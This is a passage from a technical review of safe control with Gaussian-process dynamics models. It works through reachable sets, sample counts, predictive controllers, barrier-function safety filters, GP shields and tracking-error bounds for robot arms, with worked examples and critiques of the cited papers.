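However, the sets can grow quickly. Suppose the earlier system x′ = x + u + g(x) uses the backup controller u = −0.5x, and βσ is 0.1 at every centre. If L_g = 1, a radius of r becomes 0.5r + r + 0.1 at the next step. Starting from a known state, the radius is 0.1 after one step, 0.25 after two and 11.3 after ten. If L_g = 0.3, the radius never exceeds 0.5. A second version of the method also linearises μ, so it needs Lipschitz constants only for known functions and can give smaller sets.

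Feedback also keeps the ellipsoids smaller. A fixed list of inputs cannot correct a deviation from the plan, so Koller and colleagues let each input depend on the distance between the actual state and the centre of the ellipsoid. They use the ellipsoids in a predictive controller that always keeps a plan for returning to a safe region.

Even with good feedback, the method chooses the worst possible g again at each step, as if g could change over time. The two linear systems from before show when this makes the method too cautious. This table gives long-run values, where θ has standard deviation 1 in the first two rows and magnitude at most 1 in the last two.

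| | x′ = 0.95x + θ | x′ = −0.95x + θ |
|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation, θ fixed | 20 | 0.51 |
| Standard deviation, θ redrawn at each step | 3.2 | 3.2 |
| Largest distance from zero, θ fixed | 20 | 0.51 |
| Largest distance from zero, new worst case at each step | 20 | 20 |

The last row shows the results of ellipsoidal propagation. In the first system, this method doesn't make the reachable set too wide, because the worst offset is the same at every step. In the second system, the reachable set is 39 times too wide, because only an offset that changes sign at every step could drive the state that far. Assuming a new error at each step can therefore make a prediction too confident if the method averages over the errors, but can only make it too cautious if the method takes the worst case.

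### How many sampled functions are enough?

Prajapat and colleagues avoid both problems by sampling whole functions from the GP posterior and simulating each one with the same inputs. Each function stays fixed throughout its run, so its errors persist as they would in the real system. None of the sampled functions will exactly match the true g, but the paper's first theorem gives a number of samples N that ensures, with probability at least 1 − δ, that at least one is within ε of g everywhere on the domain.

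The proof begins with the probability that a function drawn from the GP prior stays within ε of zero everywhere. This small-ball probability is written e^(−φ(ε)). Data only concentrate the GP further, so a posterior sample stays within ε of the posterior mean μ with at least this probability. However, the proof needs the sample to be close to g, which differs from μ. Moving the target from μ to g multiplies the probability by at least e^(−C), where C is an upper bound on half the squared norm of g − μ under the posterior kernel.

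A single sample is therefore close enough with probability at least e^(−(C + φ(ε))). All N independent samples miss with probability at most (1 − e^(−(C + φ(ε))))ᴺ, which is no more than δ/2 if

N ≥ ln(δ/2) / ln(1 − e^(−(C + φ(ε)))).

The remaining δ/2 is the probability that noise in the data makes the calculated C too small. The overall probability thus covers both the computer's random draws and the measurement noise. The function g is fixed and has a known norm bound B, as in the frequentist reading. Posterior samples have infinite norm for the usual kernels, which is acceptable here because they only have to be close to g in value.

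The number of samples required is roughly N = ln(2/δ) × e^(C + φ(ε)), so the exponent matters far more than δ. With δ = 0.01, N is about 800 for an exponent of 5, about 10⁵ for an exponent of 10 and about 3 × 10⁹ for an exponent of 20. If the GP has several outputs, their exponents add.

The exponent has two parts, and either can be too large. The first part, φ(ε), grows as the tolerance ε shrinks. For d inputs, it grows at most like (ln(1/ε))^(d+1) with the squared exponential kernel and (1/ε)^(d/ν) with a Matérn kernel. With d = 3 and ν = 5/2, halving ε multiplies the Matérn bound by 2.3. If C is negligible, an exponent of 10 becomes 23, and the number of samples rises from 10⁵ to 5 × 10¹⁰.

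The second part, C, depends on how much of g the data explain. If the ten far-apart measurements from the earlier example, with s = R = 0.1, B = 10 and δ = 0.01, all happen to be zero, the formula for sub-Gaussian noise gives C ≈ 1,570, which requires far more samples than any computer could handle. If the noise never exceeds 0.1 in size, a better formula in the paper gives C = 55, but that still requires more than 10²⁴ samples, even before adding φ(ε). With noise-free data, C is at most (B² − ‖μ‖²)/2, so the method becomes practical when the posterior mean accounts for most of the norm that B allows. Choosing a cautiously large B only widens an ordinary confidence band, but here it can make the required number of samples impossible to compute.

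### From samples to a reachable set

The second theorem adds a tube around each simulated trajectory. Suppose that the process noise never exceeds w̄ in size, that it and g enter the state equation with unit scale, and that the true dynamics have Lipschitz constant L. The real system and the ε-close sample start from the same state and drift apart by at most ε + w̄ in the first step. Each later step multiplies the existing distance by at most L and adds another ε + w̄. After k steps, the distance is at most

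(ε + w̄)(1 + L + L² + … + L^(k−1)).

The reachable set is the union of balls of this radius around all N simulated states, because any of them could be the one close to the true state. With probability at least 1 − δ, this set contains the true state at every step. The radius still grows exponentially if L is above 1, but it now starts at ε + w̄ instead of the full width of the confidence band. A feedback controller and a suitably weighted measure of distance can reduce L.

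Prajapat and colleagues compared this set with Koller and colleagues' ellipsoids on a simulated car making an evasive lane change. The GP modeled how the car's motion depends on its heading and steering angle, using 45 noise-free data points. The prediction covered 51 steps of 60 milliseconds, or about three seconds, with δ = 0.01. The weighted Lipschitz constant L was 1.0016, so the sum in the formula is about 53 after 51 steps. If L were 1.1, the sum would be about 1,280.

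The experiments used 2 × 10², 2 × 10⁴ and 2 × 10⁷ samples. More samples allowed a smaller ε and a tighter set, though ε fell only slowly once N was large. With enough samples, the whole set stayed within the track limits. The ellipsoids grew exponentially. They were already extremely conservative after 14 steps (0.84 seconds) and then became too large for the computer to handle.

This comparison supports the argument about persistent errors, but the conditions favoured sampling. The process noise was at most 10⁻⁶, so the step-by-step part of the calculation had almost nothing to propagate. The car also followed inputs computed with its true dynamics, so the experiment tested the prediction but not a controller that has to plan under uncertainty.

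### A controller that discards wrong samples

A predictive controller plans a sequence of inputs, applies the first one, measures the new state and plans again. In the version by Prajapat and colleagues, a single input sequence must keep every sampled system within its limits, with a margin for the tube. The sequence must also bring all the sampled systems into a terminal set, where a known input can keep them.

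When the controller replans, it needs recursive feasibility, which means that if it finds a safe plan now, it will also find one at the next step. The rest of the old plan followed by the terminal input may not qualify, because all the samples restart from the measured state. A sample that describes the real system badly may predict a violation from there, even though its earlier prediction was safe.

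The controller therefore discards any sample whose new prediction differs too much from its old one. The threshold comes from the largest difference possible for an ε-close sample, given the noise limit and the Lipschitz constant. The ε-close sample always passes, so at least one sample remains. The old plan is still feasible for every remaining sample. The controller does not refit the GP, so new measurements improve its predictions only by ruling out samples.

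By the closed-loop theorem, if the first planning problem has a solution, then with probability at least 1 − δ every later one does too, and the real system always stays within its state and input limits. The theorem requires the norm bound, bounded noise, the Lipschitz constant and a suitable terminal set. Under further conditions on the cost function, the state also converges to a neighbourhood of the target that shrinks as ε and the noise limit decrease.

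In a simulation, the controller brought a pendulum upright while keeping its angular velocity within a limit. The GP had 36 data points, and the design values were ε = 0.002, δ = 0.001 and a noise limit of 10⁻⁴. The formula required only 70 samples, which corresponds to a total exponent of about 2.4. For this and the car simulation, Prajapat and colleagues estimated the small-ball probability by counting how many sampled functions stayed close to the mean, so the stated safety probabilities are only as accurate as those estimates.

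Computing time is another obstacle. One optimisation step took about 105 milliseconds on a server processor with a powerful graphics card, seven times the pendulum's 15-millisecond time step. The controller also ran only one optimisation step each time it planned, whereas the theorem assumes it solves the planning problem fully.

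## How do predictive controllers and safety filters keep a system safe at run time?

In model predictive control (MPC), the controller searches at every time step for the sequence of inputs that minimises a cost, such as the distance from a target, while keeping all the predicted states within their limits. Because it replans after each input, it can correct earlier prediction errors. Each plan covers only a limited number of steps, so it usually has to end in a terminal set, where a known controller can keep the system safe from then on.

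### Keeping the last safe plan in reserve

Koller and colleagues assume a backup controller and a region from which this controller always keeps the system within its limits. For a car, the backup could be a simple controller that stabilises it near the centre of its lane. Each plan has a sequence of ellipsoids that contain every state the system could reach. A plan is acceptable if its ellipsoids stay within the state limits, its inputs stay within the input limits, and the last ellipsoid lies inside the backup region.

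If the solver finds an acceptable plan, the controller stores it and applies its first input. If the solver finds none at the next step, the controller continues the stored plan and switches to the backup controller when the plan runs out. By their Theorem 8, the system stays within its limits at all times with probability at least 1 − δ. The proof is by induction. The system starts in the backup region, and from then on there is always a plan that leads back there, either a new one or the rest of the old one. Refitting the GP does not invalidate the old plan. If the true dynamics were in the band when the controller made that plan, the plan's ellipsoids still contain the real trajectory.

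The theorem does not establish recursive feasibility. Koller and colleagues state that they cannot show it without further assumptions, because when the horizon moves forward one step, there may be no input rule that keeps the new last ellipsoid inside the backup region. Safety does not depend on recursive feasibility, but performance can suffer without it, because a controller that often fails to find a new plan keeps returning to the backup region instead of doing its task.

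A plan for returning to safety is also a poor guide to long-term performance. A racing driver must look much further ahead to judge a corner than to plan an emergency stop. The controller therefore optimises two trajectories together. The longer one estimates performance with an approximate Gaussian prediction, and the shorter one uses the ellipsoids to guarantee a return to safety. Both must start with the same input, so the approximation affects performance but not safety.

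In the main simulation, a cart had to carry an upright pole to a point 0.4 metres from the end of the cart's rail without letting the pole fall. One controller had a return plan two steps long. The comparison controller had none and enforced the limits only through the approximate Gaussian prediction. Each setting was repeated six times with eight episodes per repetition, for a total of 48 runs. The cost is the squared distance from the goal, summed over the final episode and averaged over successful runs.

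| Steps in the performance plan | Failed runs without return plan | Failed runs with return plan | Cost without return plan | Cost with return plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 87.5% | 0% | 282 | over 1,000 |
| 10 | 10.4% | 0% | 164 | 661 |
| 15 | 18.7% | 0% | 153 | 163 |

With the longest performance plan, ensuring safety reduced performance only slightly. The comparison controller failed there mainly because its solver sometimes found no plan and it had no fallback. In a separate pendulum experiment aimed only at collecting informative data, a return plan of four steps worked best. With one step, the system could hardly leave the backup region, and with five, the uncertainty at the end of the plan was often too large.

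These runs do not test the theorem's 1 − δ probability guarantee, because Koller and colleagues fixed β at 2. They also designed the backup controller from the true dynamics, which an engineer would not know. No failures in 48 runs is compatible with a true failure rate of up to 6 per cent.

### Planning for the best and the worst case

A controller can stay safe this way without ever learning enough to do its task well. *Safe and Near-Optimal Control with Online Dynamics Learning* presents SageDynX, a method that also guarantees sufficient learning, without resetting the system. Every plan it executes is pessimistic, meaning it must respect the limits and end in a safe set for every dynamics function in the band. SageDynX can choose among these plans optimistically, picking one that reaches an informative state, where the band is wide, under at least one function in the band.

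The real system may not reach that state, because its dynamics may differ from the optimistic guess. The attempt still produces useful data. If the system follows the predicted path closely, it gets near the informative state. If it ends up somewhere else, the model must have been inaccurate at some point on the way, and the measurement at that point is informative.

To turn this into a guarantee, the controller has to aim for a wider band than it strictly needs. Let L be the Lipschitz constant of the dynamics under the planned policy, L_w that of the band's width, w̄ the noise limit and H the number of planned steps. To be sure of a measurement where the band is at least c wide, the controller must plan for a state where the width is at least

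c + L_w(c + w̄)(1 + M + M² + … + M^(H−1)), with M = L + L_w.

With L = 1, L_w = 0.1, no noise and the 31 steps used in the experiments, this is about 19c. The guaranteed accuracy can therefore be much lower than an engineer might want, particularly if the dynamics amplify small differences.

SageDynX explores only while learning could still improve its performance noticeably. It compares the highest reward possible under any dynamics function in the band with a reward that a pessimistically safe plan is sure to achieve. If the two are close, more data couldn't help much, so the system returns to the safe set and uses the pessimistic plan. Otherwise, it heads for an informative state, preferably one near the optimistic path, always keeping a safe route back that it rarely needs to take. It replans as soon as it has a useful measurement.

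By Theorem 2 of the paper, with probability at least 1 − δ, the system is safe at all times, every planning problem has a solution (recursive feasibility), exploration ends after a bounded number of rounds, and the final policy is nearly optimal among those that the system can discover safely. Recursive feasibility holds because the method intersects each new band with all the earlier ones. The set of possible dynamics therefore never grows, so the rest of an old plan stays valid for every function that remains. The terminal set never shrinks, and its controller keeps the system inside it for every function in the band, so the planner can always extend the old plan by another step.

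The theorem makes strong assumptions. It assumes that the noise has a known limit, that the controller can steer between any two states in the safe set under every dynamics function in the band, and that the dynamics inside the safe set are known to a small tolerance from the start. The near-optimality guarantee applies to rewards over a finite horizon. The paper also proves that, with a squared exponential kernel, every algorithm needs a number of samples that grows at least as fast as 1/ε² as the tolerance ε shrinks. SageDynX exceeds this minimum by only a logarithmic factor, but the power of the logarithm grows with the number of state variables.

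In simulation, SageDynX steered a drone along a heart-shaped path and a car along a track, with ten random seeds each. Its accumulated deviation from a controller that knew the true dynamics was about a tenth as large as for two alternatives, one that never learned and one that explored first and optimised afterwards. Neither the drone nor the car broke a limit. Computing a control sequence for the car took 32 milliseconds on average, about half its time step.

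The implementation checked each plan against 15 sampled dynamics functions instead of the whole band, and it omitted the extra margin around the samples that the theory requires. Under the sampling theorem of Prajapat and colleagues, 15 samples are enough for δ = 0.01 only if each has about a 30 per cent chance of being close to the true dynamics everywhere. The paper does not show this. It describes choosing the number of samples by calibration, so the clean record is better evidence for the planning strategy than for the stated probability.

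### Correcting a proposed input

A safety filter leaves the task to another controller, which may be a neural network that nobody has verified. It checks each input the network proposes and, if necessary, replaces it with the closest one that it can certify. Many filters use a control barrier function b, which is non-negative at safe states and negative elsewhere. The filter requires

b(xₜ₊₁) ≥ (1 − α) b(xₜ), with α between 0 and 1.

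With α = 0.5, the system may use up at most half of its remaining margin b in one step, so b never becomes negative. For a car approaching a wall, b has to be the distance to the wall minus the braking distance. If b were the distance alone, there might be no input that satisfies the condition at full speed.

The GP band enters through the prediction of b. Take a system with one state and an upper limit on x, and let d be the distance to this limit:

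xₜ₊₁ = xₜ + uₜ + g₀(xₜ) + g₁(xₜ)uₜ

The unknown g₀ is a drift, and g₁ is an error in the actuator's strength. With b = d, the barrier condition requires the total error g₀ + g₁u to be at most αd − u. The filter uses the band's upper edge to guarantee this for every function in the band.

Because the error is linear in u, a suitable kernel is k₀(x, x′) + uu′k₁(x, x′). The posterior mean is then μ₀ + μ₁u, and the posterior variance is a quadratic in u, where ρ is the posterior covariance of g₀ and g₁. The condition becomes

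β√(σ₀² + 2ρu + σ₁²u²) ≤ αd − μ₀ − (1 + μ₁)u.

The square root is the length of a vector whose entries are linear in u (plus constants), and the right-hand side is also linear in u, so the condition is a second-order cone constraint. The inputs that satisfy it form a convex set, so standard solvers can reliably find the one closest to the proposed input. The same derivation works with several inputs. In continuous time, it works for any smooth b, because the rate of change of b is linear in the velocity of the state. If the error does not depend on u, the left-hand side is constant and the constraint is linear, as in the filter of Cheng and colleagues.

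For example, let β = 2, α = 0.5, σ₀ = 0.2 and σ₁ = 0.6, with μ₀, μ₁ and ρ all zero. At a distance of 1 from the limit, the filter allows inputs from −2.36 to 0.09. If the network proposes 0.4, the filter applies 0.09 instead. It also rejects inputs below −2.36, even though they push away from the limit, because larger inputs magnify the effect of uncertainty about the actuator.

### When no input is admissible

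At a distance of 0.4, no input satisfies the condition. The actuator's true strength is 1 + g₁, and the band for this value runs from −0.2 to 2.2, which includes values at which braking does nothing or pushes the wrong way. Braking harder therefore adds uncertainty faster than margin.

If 1 + μ₁ is greater than βσ₁, the band for the strength excludes zero, and a large enough input away from the limit always works, unless it exceeds what the actuator can deliver. Otherwise, with ρ = 0, an admissible input exists only if

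αd − μ₀ ≥ σ₀√(β² − (1 + μ₁)²/σ₁²).

With the numbers above, the system has to be at least 0.44 from the limit.

Data can restore an admissible input if the system collects them early enough. Suppose that g₀ and g₁ hardly vary with x and that the measurement noise is 0.1. If the system applies the admissible input −0.5 at a distance of 1 and moves exactly as predicted, σ₁ falls from 0.6 to 0.36, and the band for the strength shrinks to between 0.28 and 1.72. At a distance of 0.4, every input of −0.09 or below is now admissible. A measurement with u = 0 would have left σ₁ at 0.6. The system therefore has to test its brakes before it needs them, and a filter that only makes the smallest correction will not do this by itself.

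The barrier thus guarantees, with probability at least 1 − δ, that the system stays safe as long as an admissible input exists at every step. A predictive controller with a stored plan does not need this condition, because it can always fall back on that plan.

Correcting an unsafe input as little as possible can also interfere with the task. Koller and colleagues give an example in which a system at position 0 can move one step left, stay, or move one step right. Moving left has the highest reward but is unsafe, while moving right is safe and has a slightly lower reward. A controller that ignores the safety limits proposes moving left. The closest safe input is to stay, so the system remains at 0 forever, even though it could have moved right. This is why they optimise performance and safety together.

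### A shield that simulates the backup controller

*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* (Goodall, 2026) uses a filter that accepts the proposed input or replaces it with one from a backup controller. Before accepting an input, the filter predicts what would happen if the system applied it once and then followed the backup controller for N steps. It accepts the input only if the predicted ellipsoids all avoid unsafe states and the last one lies inside a set that the system never leaves under the backup controller. The system can therefore operate well outside this set as long as the backup controller can bring it back. The learning algorithm trains its policy on simulated runs inside the GP model, so crashes during this training do no harm.

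The safety argument has two parts. By Theorem 3.1, if each accepted input allows a recovery with probability at least 1 − εₜ, the probability of any violation is at most the sum of the εₜ. This union bound is sound. For a run of 1,000 steps with εₜ = 10⁻⁴, it guarantees safety with probability at least 90 per cent. To show that the ellipsoids achieve this εₜ, Theorem 4.1 assumes that skewness and all higher moments are negligible. That assumption is not enough, because the shield uses moment matching, which treats model error as independent noise at each step. The predicted variance can therefore be far too small even if the true distribution is Gaussian.

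The ellipsoids are also smaller than the proof requires, because Goodall sets their size from the quantile of a one-dimensional Gaussian. For εₜ = 10⁻⁴, the ellipsoid extends 3.7 standard deviations, which in four dimensions leaves out 0.8 per cent of the distribution instead of 0.01 per cent. If the limits are linear, each one still holds at any single step with probability 1 − εₜ under the Gaussian model, but a recovery must respect all of them at every step. Over 100 recovery steps, a union bound puts the probability of violating each limit at up to 1 per cent.

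Goodall checked the Gaussian assumption by simulating 5,000 trajectories per task and testing each step for skewness and kurtosis. The pendulum-on-a-cart task mostly passed, but in the obstacle-avoidance tasks, most of the later steps failed the skewness test.

In all ten simulated tasks, the shielded system was safe in every evaluation at the end of training, over five runs per task. In seven of them, it also matched or exceeded the rewards of the other fully safe methods, according to the paper. The results for a cart that must keep a pole upright while moving at a target speed show the cost of caution:

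| Method | Average reward | Share of safe runs |
|---|---|---|
| GP shield | 30.7 | 100% |
| Dynamic model predictive shielding, which knows the true dynamics | 65.1 | 100% |
| Constrained policy optimisation, which limits only the average cost | 152.0 | 98.0% |
| PPO with a penalty for violations | 171.0 | 81.1% |

The perfect scores do not cover early training, when the GP was still poorly calibrated and the shielded system broke its limits. A real robot would most need protection during this period. On a simulated hopping robot with 11 state variables, the shield overrode the learned policy at every step, so the backup controller alone earned the full 1,000 points for staying upright.

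The analytic prediction is at least much faster than simulation. To confirm with 99 per cent confidence that the failure probability is at most 10⁻⁴, a shield would need about 46,000 simulated recoveries without a failure for each input it checks. In a timing test on the cart, the analytic check took 2.8 seconds for 40 recovery steps, while simulating only 5,000 samples took 47 seconds. However, 2.8 seconds is still too slow for balancing a real pole.

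### Testing a policy on sampled dynamics

Vignola and colleagues use samples to choose a policy before each episode, rather than to check inputs while the system runs. The policy must be safe on all M sampled dynamics functions. Their algorithm draws these functions once from the GP prior and, after each episode, clips them to the latest confidence band. As more data arrive, the samples become more alike, and more policies are safe on all of them.

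The policy must also visit states with enough total uncertainty. This constraint has no effect if the most rewarding policy is already informative enough. When no safe policy can satisfy it any longer, the algorithm stops exploring and only maximises reward. Many other methods instead add an exploration bonus to the reward, and an engineer has to tune its size.

"Safe" has a weaker meaning in this work than in the previous methods. Each state has a cost, and a policy is safe if its expected total cost over an episode is at most d. If a collision has a cost of 1 and d = 0.1, a policy that crashes in one episode out of ten counts as safe. Theorem 1 guarantees that, with probability at least 1 − 2δ, the policies used in all episodes meet this limit. A second theorem guarantees that, after finitely many episodes, the algorithm finds a policy nearly as good as the best one it can reach through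 a continuous series of safe changes.

Both theorems require at least one sample to be within ζ of the true dynamics everywhere, as in the reachability method of Prajapat and colleagues. The number of samples needed again grows exponentially, here with n(B²/2 + φ(ζ)), where n is the number of state components and φ is the small-ball exponent from that method. Since the samples come from the prior, collecting data does not reduce this number.

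To allow for the remaining gap ζ, the algorithm must lower the cost limit by ζ√n T²C/s, where T is the number of steps, C the largest cost of a single step and s the standard deviation of the process noise. With n = 2, T = 100, C = 1 and s = 0.1, this is about 141,000ζ. To keep the reduction below 1, which is 1% of the largest possible total cost, some sample must match the true dynamics to within 0.000007, and that takes an extremely large number of samples.

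The GP experiments used 30 samples. For δ = 0.01 and two state components, this satisfies the theorem's sample requirement only if B is below 1.4, even if φ(ζ) were zero. Vignola and colleagues describe their bound as a conservative worst case and report that far fewer samples suffice in practice. Their theory also does not cover the main runs, which drew a new random error at every step instead of keeping each sampled function fixed. The optimiser penalised violations of the cost limit but did not strictly enforce it.

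In simulations of swinging up a pendulum and a pole on a cart, the algorithm kept the cost within its limit in every episode over five seeds and achieved nearly optimal rewards. A version that enforced the limit only on the GP's mean exceeded it in both tasks, so even 30 samples captured some of the relevant uncertainty. In a separate comparison, the algorithm also had no violations when it used fixed functions from the prior, but it had small violations on the cart task when it drew new functions from the posterior for each episode.

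Vignola and colleagues also tested the approach on a remote-controlled race car, which had to drive around a stack of tyres to reach a goal. The controller ran 60 times a second. Because the motors and the motion-capture system had delays, it used the five most recent measurements, 45 numbers in all. It started from a policy trained on recorded drives and continued to learn on the car. Over three seeds, it improved on the initial policy's reward while keeping the collision cost, measured as lost kinetic energy, within the limit. A version that used only the average cost estimate had higher collision costs.

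This controller used an ensemble of neural networks instead of a GP, and the paper describes it as an empirical heuristic that the theorems do not cover. The trial is evidence that requiring a policy to be safe under several models at once can help on a fast physical system, but it did not test a GP confidence band.

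## What can be guaranteed when feedback control compensates with a Gaussian process?

A robot arm holding a heavy tool sags unless its motors supply extra torque. If a GP has learned how much torque is missing, the controller can add the predicted amount at every moment and leave only the prediction error for feedback to correct. Such a controller follows a reference trajectory, without planning ahead as a predictive controller does or rejecting inputs as a barrier filter does. Its certificate is an upper limit on the tracking error, the distance between the system and the reference. If the limit is 0.3 metres, an engineer can keep the system safe by choosing a reference that stays more than 0.3 metres from every obstacle.

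### From the confidence band to the tracking error

Take a system whose velocity the controller sets directly, apart from an unknown drift g:

ẋ = u + g(x)

The dot means rate of change. Let x_d be the reference and e = x − x_d the tracking error. The controller applies

u = ẋ_d − μ(x) − ke.

The first term follows the reference, the second cancels the predicted drift, and the third pulls the system back in proportion to the error. The number k is the feedback gain. Substituting u into the first equation gives

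ė = −ke + (g(x) − μ(x)).

If g lies in the confidence band, the bracket is at most βσ in size. Whenever |e| is larger than βσ/k, the feedback term therefore outweighs the model error and |e| falls. If σ is an upper limit on the uncertainty at every state the system visits, solving the equation gives

|e(t)| ≤ |e(0)| exp(−kt) + (βσ/k)(1 − exp(−kt)).

The initial error decays, leaving an error of at most βσ/k. As with the earlier certificates, this bound holds at all times with probability at least 1 − δ. Control engineers call such an error ultimately bounded, meaning that it comes within a fixed radius after a finite time and then stays there. Here that radius can be any value above βσ/k.

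Suppose k = 5 and σ = 0.1, which is about the uncertainty at a measured input in the earlier example with ten far-apart measurements. The certified error is 0.04 with the customary β = 2, but 0.34 with β = 17, roughly the value the theorem required in that example. Reducing the error to 0.04 with β = 17 requires raising the gain k to 42.5. The GP still helps, since the norm bound B = 10 by itself only implies |g| ≤ 10, which would give a certified error of 2 without compensation.

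β does not appear in the control law, so the system moves in exactly the same way whichever value the engineer uses. Choosing β by hand, which Scampicchio and colleagues describe as typical, changes only the error that the engineer claims to guarantee.

### Feedback linearisation

Motors usually produce forces, which change a system's velocity and only indirectly its position. Umlauft and Hirche (2019), in *Feedback Linearization based on Gaussian Processes with event-triggered Online Learning*, cover systems of this kind. With position x₁ and velocity x₂, the equations are

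ẋ₁ = x₂ and ẋ₂ = g(x) + b(x)u,

where b is the strength of the input. Subtracting the predicted g and dividing by b makes the system behave almost like a linear one, hence the name feedback linearisation.

The analysis reduces to the scalar case by combining the position error e₁ and the velocity error e₂ into one number, r = λe₁ + e₂, with λ positive. If b is known, the controller

u = (ẍ_d − μ(x) − λe₂ − kr) / b(x)

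gives ṙ = −kr + (g − μ), so r settles within βσ/k. Since e₂ is the rate of change of e₁, the definition of r also says that ė₁ = −λe₁ + r. The position error therefore settles within βσ/(λk). With λ = k = 5 and σ = 0.1, this is 0.008 for β = 2 and 0.068 for β = 17.

When b is known, as it is for many mechanical systems, Umlauft and Hirche prove that the error is ultimately bounded for every positive gain. If the GP must also learn b, the proof requires a gain above some threshold, because an error in b distorts the controller's corrections, which grow with the tracking error. They cannot compute this threshold without further knowledge. Learning b is also ambiguous because measurements give only the sum g + bu, which many pairs of functions can fit.

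Their controller learns while it runs, but it adds a measurement only when the model's uncertainty is too large to guarantee that the error shrinks. By the equation for r, the error is certain to shrink as long as βσ at the current state is below k|r|. With noise-free measurements, σ drops to zero at each new data point, and Umlauft and Hirche prove that the tracking error converges to zero, but with noisy measurements they prove only that it is ultimately bounded. The theory assumes that the controller has access to the exact state, and they tested the controller only in simulation.

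### Robot arms and errors with many components

An arm with several joints has a position error and a velocity error for each one. To extend the argument, let e be the vector of all these errors and V a Lyapunov function that is quadratic in e. Suppose its rate of change satisfies

V̇ ≤ −a‖e‖² + c‖e‖Δ,

where Δ is the largest model error that the band allows. V then falls whenever ‖e‖ is above cΔ/a. In the scalar case, V = e²/2, a = k, c = 1 and Δ = βσ, which gives the earlier result.

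When the error has several components, the level sets of V are usually ellipsoids. The error can move towards an ellipsoid's long axis, so ‖e‖ may grow for a while even though V is falling. The error is only certain to end up near the smallest level set that contains the ball of radius cΔ/a. If the longest axis of the ellipsoid is m times the shortest, the ultimate bound is mcΔ/a.

*Stable Gaussian Process based Tracking Control of Euler-Lagrange Systems* (Beckers, Kulić and Hirche, 2018) applies this argument to computed torque control, a standard method for robot arms. A physics model calculates the torques for the desired motion, the GP adds its prediction of the missing torque, and feedback acts like a spring and damper between the arm and the reference. The paper's V is the sum of the kinetic energy of the velocity error, the energy stored in the virtual spring, and a small term that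 multiplies the position and velocity errors. Without this last term, V̇ would contain a negative damping term in the velocity error but no negative term in the position error, so the proof could not rule out an arm stuck at a large constant offset.

Beckers and colleagues give an explicit formula for the radius in terms of the gains, the physics model and Δ. In this formula, the radius is proportional to the model error because V is quadratic in e, so halving the width of the band halves the certified tracking error. They write that the radius depends quadratically on the model error, which does not match their formula.

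Both papers take β from the 2009 formula of Srinivas and colleagues. In the ten-measurement example, this β is about 1,600, which would make the certified scalar error 32 instead of 0.34. The formula also assumes bounded noise, whereas both papers assume Gaussian noise. Using the later determinant form solves both problems without changing the rest of the argument.

### High gains and gains that follow the uncertainty

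Raising k alone reduces the certified error βσ/k, but sensor noise limits how small the error can get. If the measured error is wrong by up to 0.01, the system can settle up to βσ/k + 0.01 from the reference, so no gain brings the guaranteed bound below 0.01. The controller also multiplies the sensor noise by k, so the noise moves the input by up to 0.05 at k = 5 and up to 0.43 at k = 42.5.

Actuators also limit the gain k. With k = 42.5, an initial error of 1 requires a correction of 42.5, and if the motor cannot deliver it, the equation for ė and the certificate no longer hold. In the scalar example, a digital controller that updates every 0.05 seconds becomes unstable once k exceeds 40. A high gain also makes an arm stiffer, and therefore more dangerous to a person who bumps into it.

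Beckers and colleagues therefore let the gains depend on the GP's variance, so that the arm stays compliant where data are plentiful and stiffens where they are scarce. They simulated an arm with two one-metre links. Their physics model had masses and lengths that were wrong by 10 per cent, and it omitted a torque that acted on the simulated arm. The GP had 576 training points.

| Controller | Position gain | Velocity gain | Largest position error | Largest velocity error |
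|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computed torque without GP | 10 | 10 | 0.242 | 0.238 |
| With GP, fixed gains | 7.01 | 6.06 | 0.107 | 0.123 |
| With GP, variable gains | 7.01–9.38 | 6.06–9.38 | 0.082 | 0.100 |

Most of the improvement came from the compensation, which more than halved the position error at lower gains. Varying the gains reduced it by another 23 per cent, mainly because the arm stiffened when its path left the training area. In a separate test on 30 random one-dimensional systems, the GP controller had a smaller maximum error than ordinary computed torque on every system, with gains about a tenth as large. The paper does not compare any of these errors with the radius that the theorem certifies.

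### Uncertainty where the system actually goes

The formula βσ/k requires an upper limit on σ at every state the system visits, but those states depend on the tracking error, which the formula is supposed to bound. Beckers and colleagues note that the state is bounded, so some region must contain it. This is enough to prove that an ultimate bound exists, but to calculate a small one, the engineer has to show that the system stays where σ is small.

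Lederer, Umlauft and Hirche (2023), in *Episodic Gaussian Process-Based Learning Control with Vanishing Tracking Errors*, resolve the circularity using a limit on how fast σ can change. If σ has Lipschitz constant L_σ, its value at the actual state is at most σ_ref + L_σ|e|, where σ_ref is the largest uncertainty on the reference, which is known in advance. In the scalar case,

|e| settles within βσ_ref / (k − βL_σ), provided that k > βL_σ.

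For a squared exponential kernel with a = ℓ = 1, L_σ is 1. If the gain is too low for this formula, the bound β/k still holds because σ never exceeds its prior value of 1.

| β | Gain k | Certified error if σ = 0.1 everywhere | Certified error if σ = 0.1 only on the reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5 | 0.04 | 0.067 |
| 17 | 5 | 0.34 | 3.4 |
| 17 | 20 | 0.085 | 0.57 |
| 17 | 42.5 | 0.04 | 0.067 |

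A large β now increases the certified error more than before. At k = 5, raising β from 2 to 17 multiplies the error by 51, because the feedback is then too weak for us to prove that the system stays near its data. Measurements on both sides of the reference would help, since σ would then rise more slowly than the Lipschitz constant allows.

For systems with several state variables, Lederer and colleagues turn the formula into a small differential equation that gives an error bound that changes over time. In a simulation with 25 data points covering only half of the relevant region, the bound grew while the reference passed through the half without data and shrank afterwards. The observed error followed the same pattern but was much smaller. The bound remained conservative even after they replaced the GP's error band with the true model error, so the width of the band was not the only cause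 of the conservatism.

### How much data a small error requires

Lederer and colleagues also prove how the tracking error falls as data accumulate. Their proof uses the Bayesian band, which assumes that g is drawn from the GP prior. They define a data density ρ at each state. For a squared exponential kernel with a = ℓ = 1, the density is at least ρ if at least ρs² measurements lie within 1/√(2ρ) of the state, where s is the noise standard deviation. The uncertainty is then at most √(2/ρ).

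With s = 0.1, a density of 100 requires one measurement within 0.07 and guarantees that σ is at most 0.14. A density of 10,000 requires 100 measurements within 0.007 and guarantees that σ is at most 0.014. If the gain rises slowly enough with β, the certified tracking error also shrinks in proportion to 1/√ρ. Reducing the error to a tenth therefore requires 100 times as many points within a tenth of the distance, or about 1,000 times as many per unit of length along the path.

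A system can collect such data by repeating the same trajectory. If it stays within a distance v of the reference during one run, so do its measurements. Sampling often enough then brings σ on the reference down to at most 4v, and with a high enough gain, the certified error for the next run is at most ξv, where the engineer chooses ξ below 1. The bound shrinks by this factor with each run.

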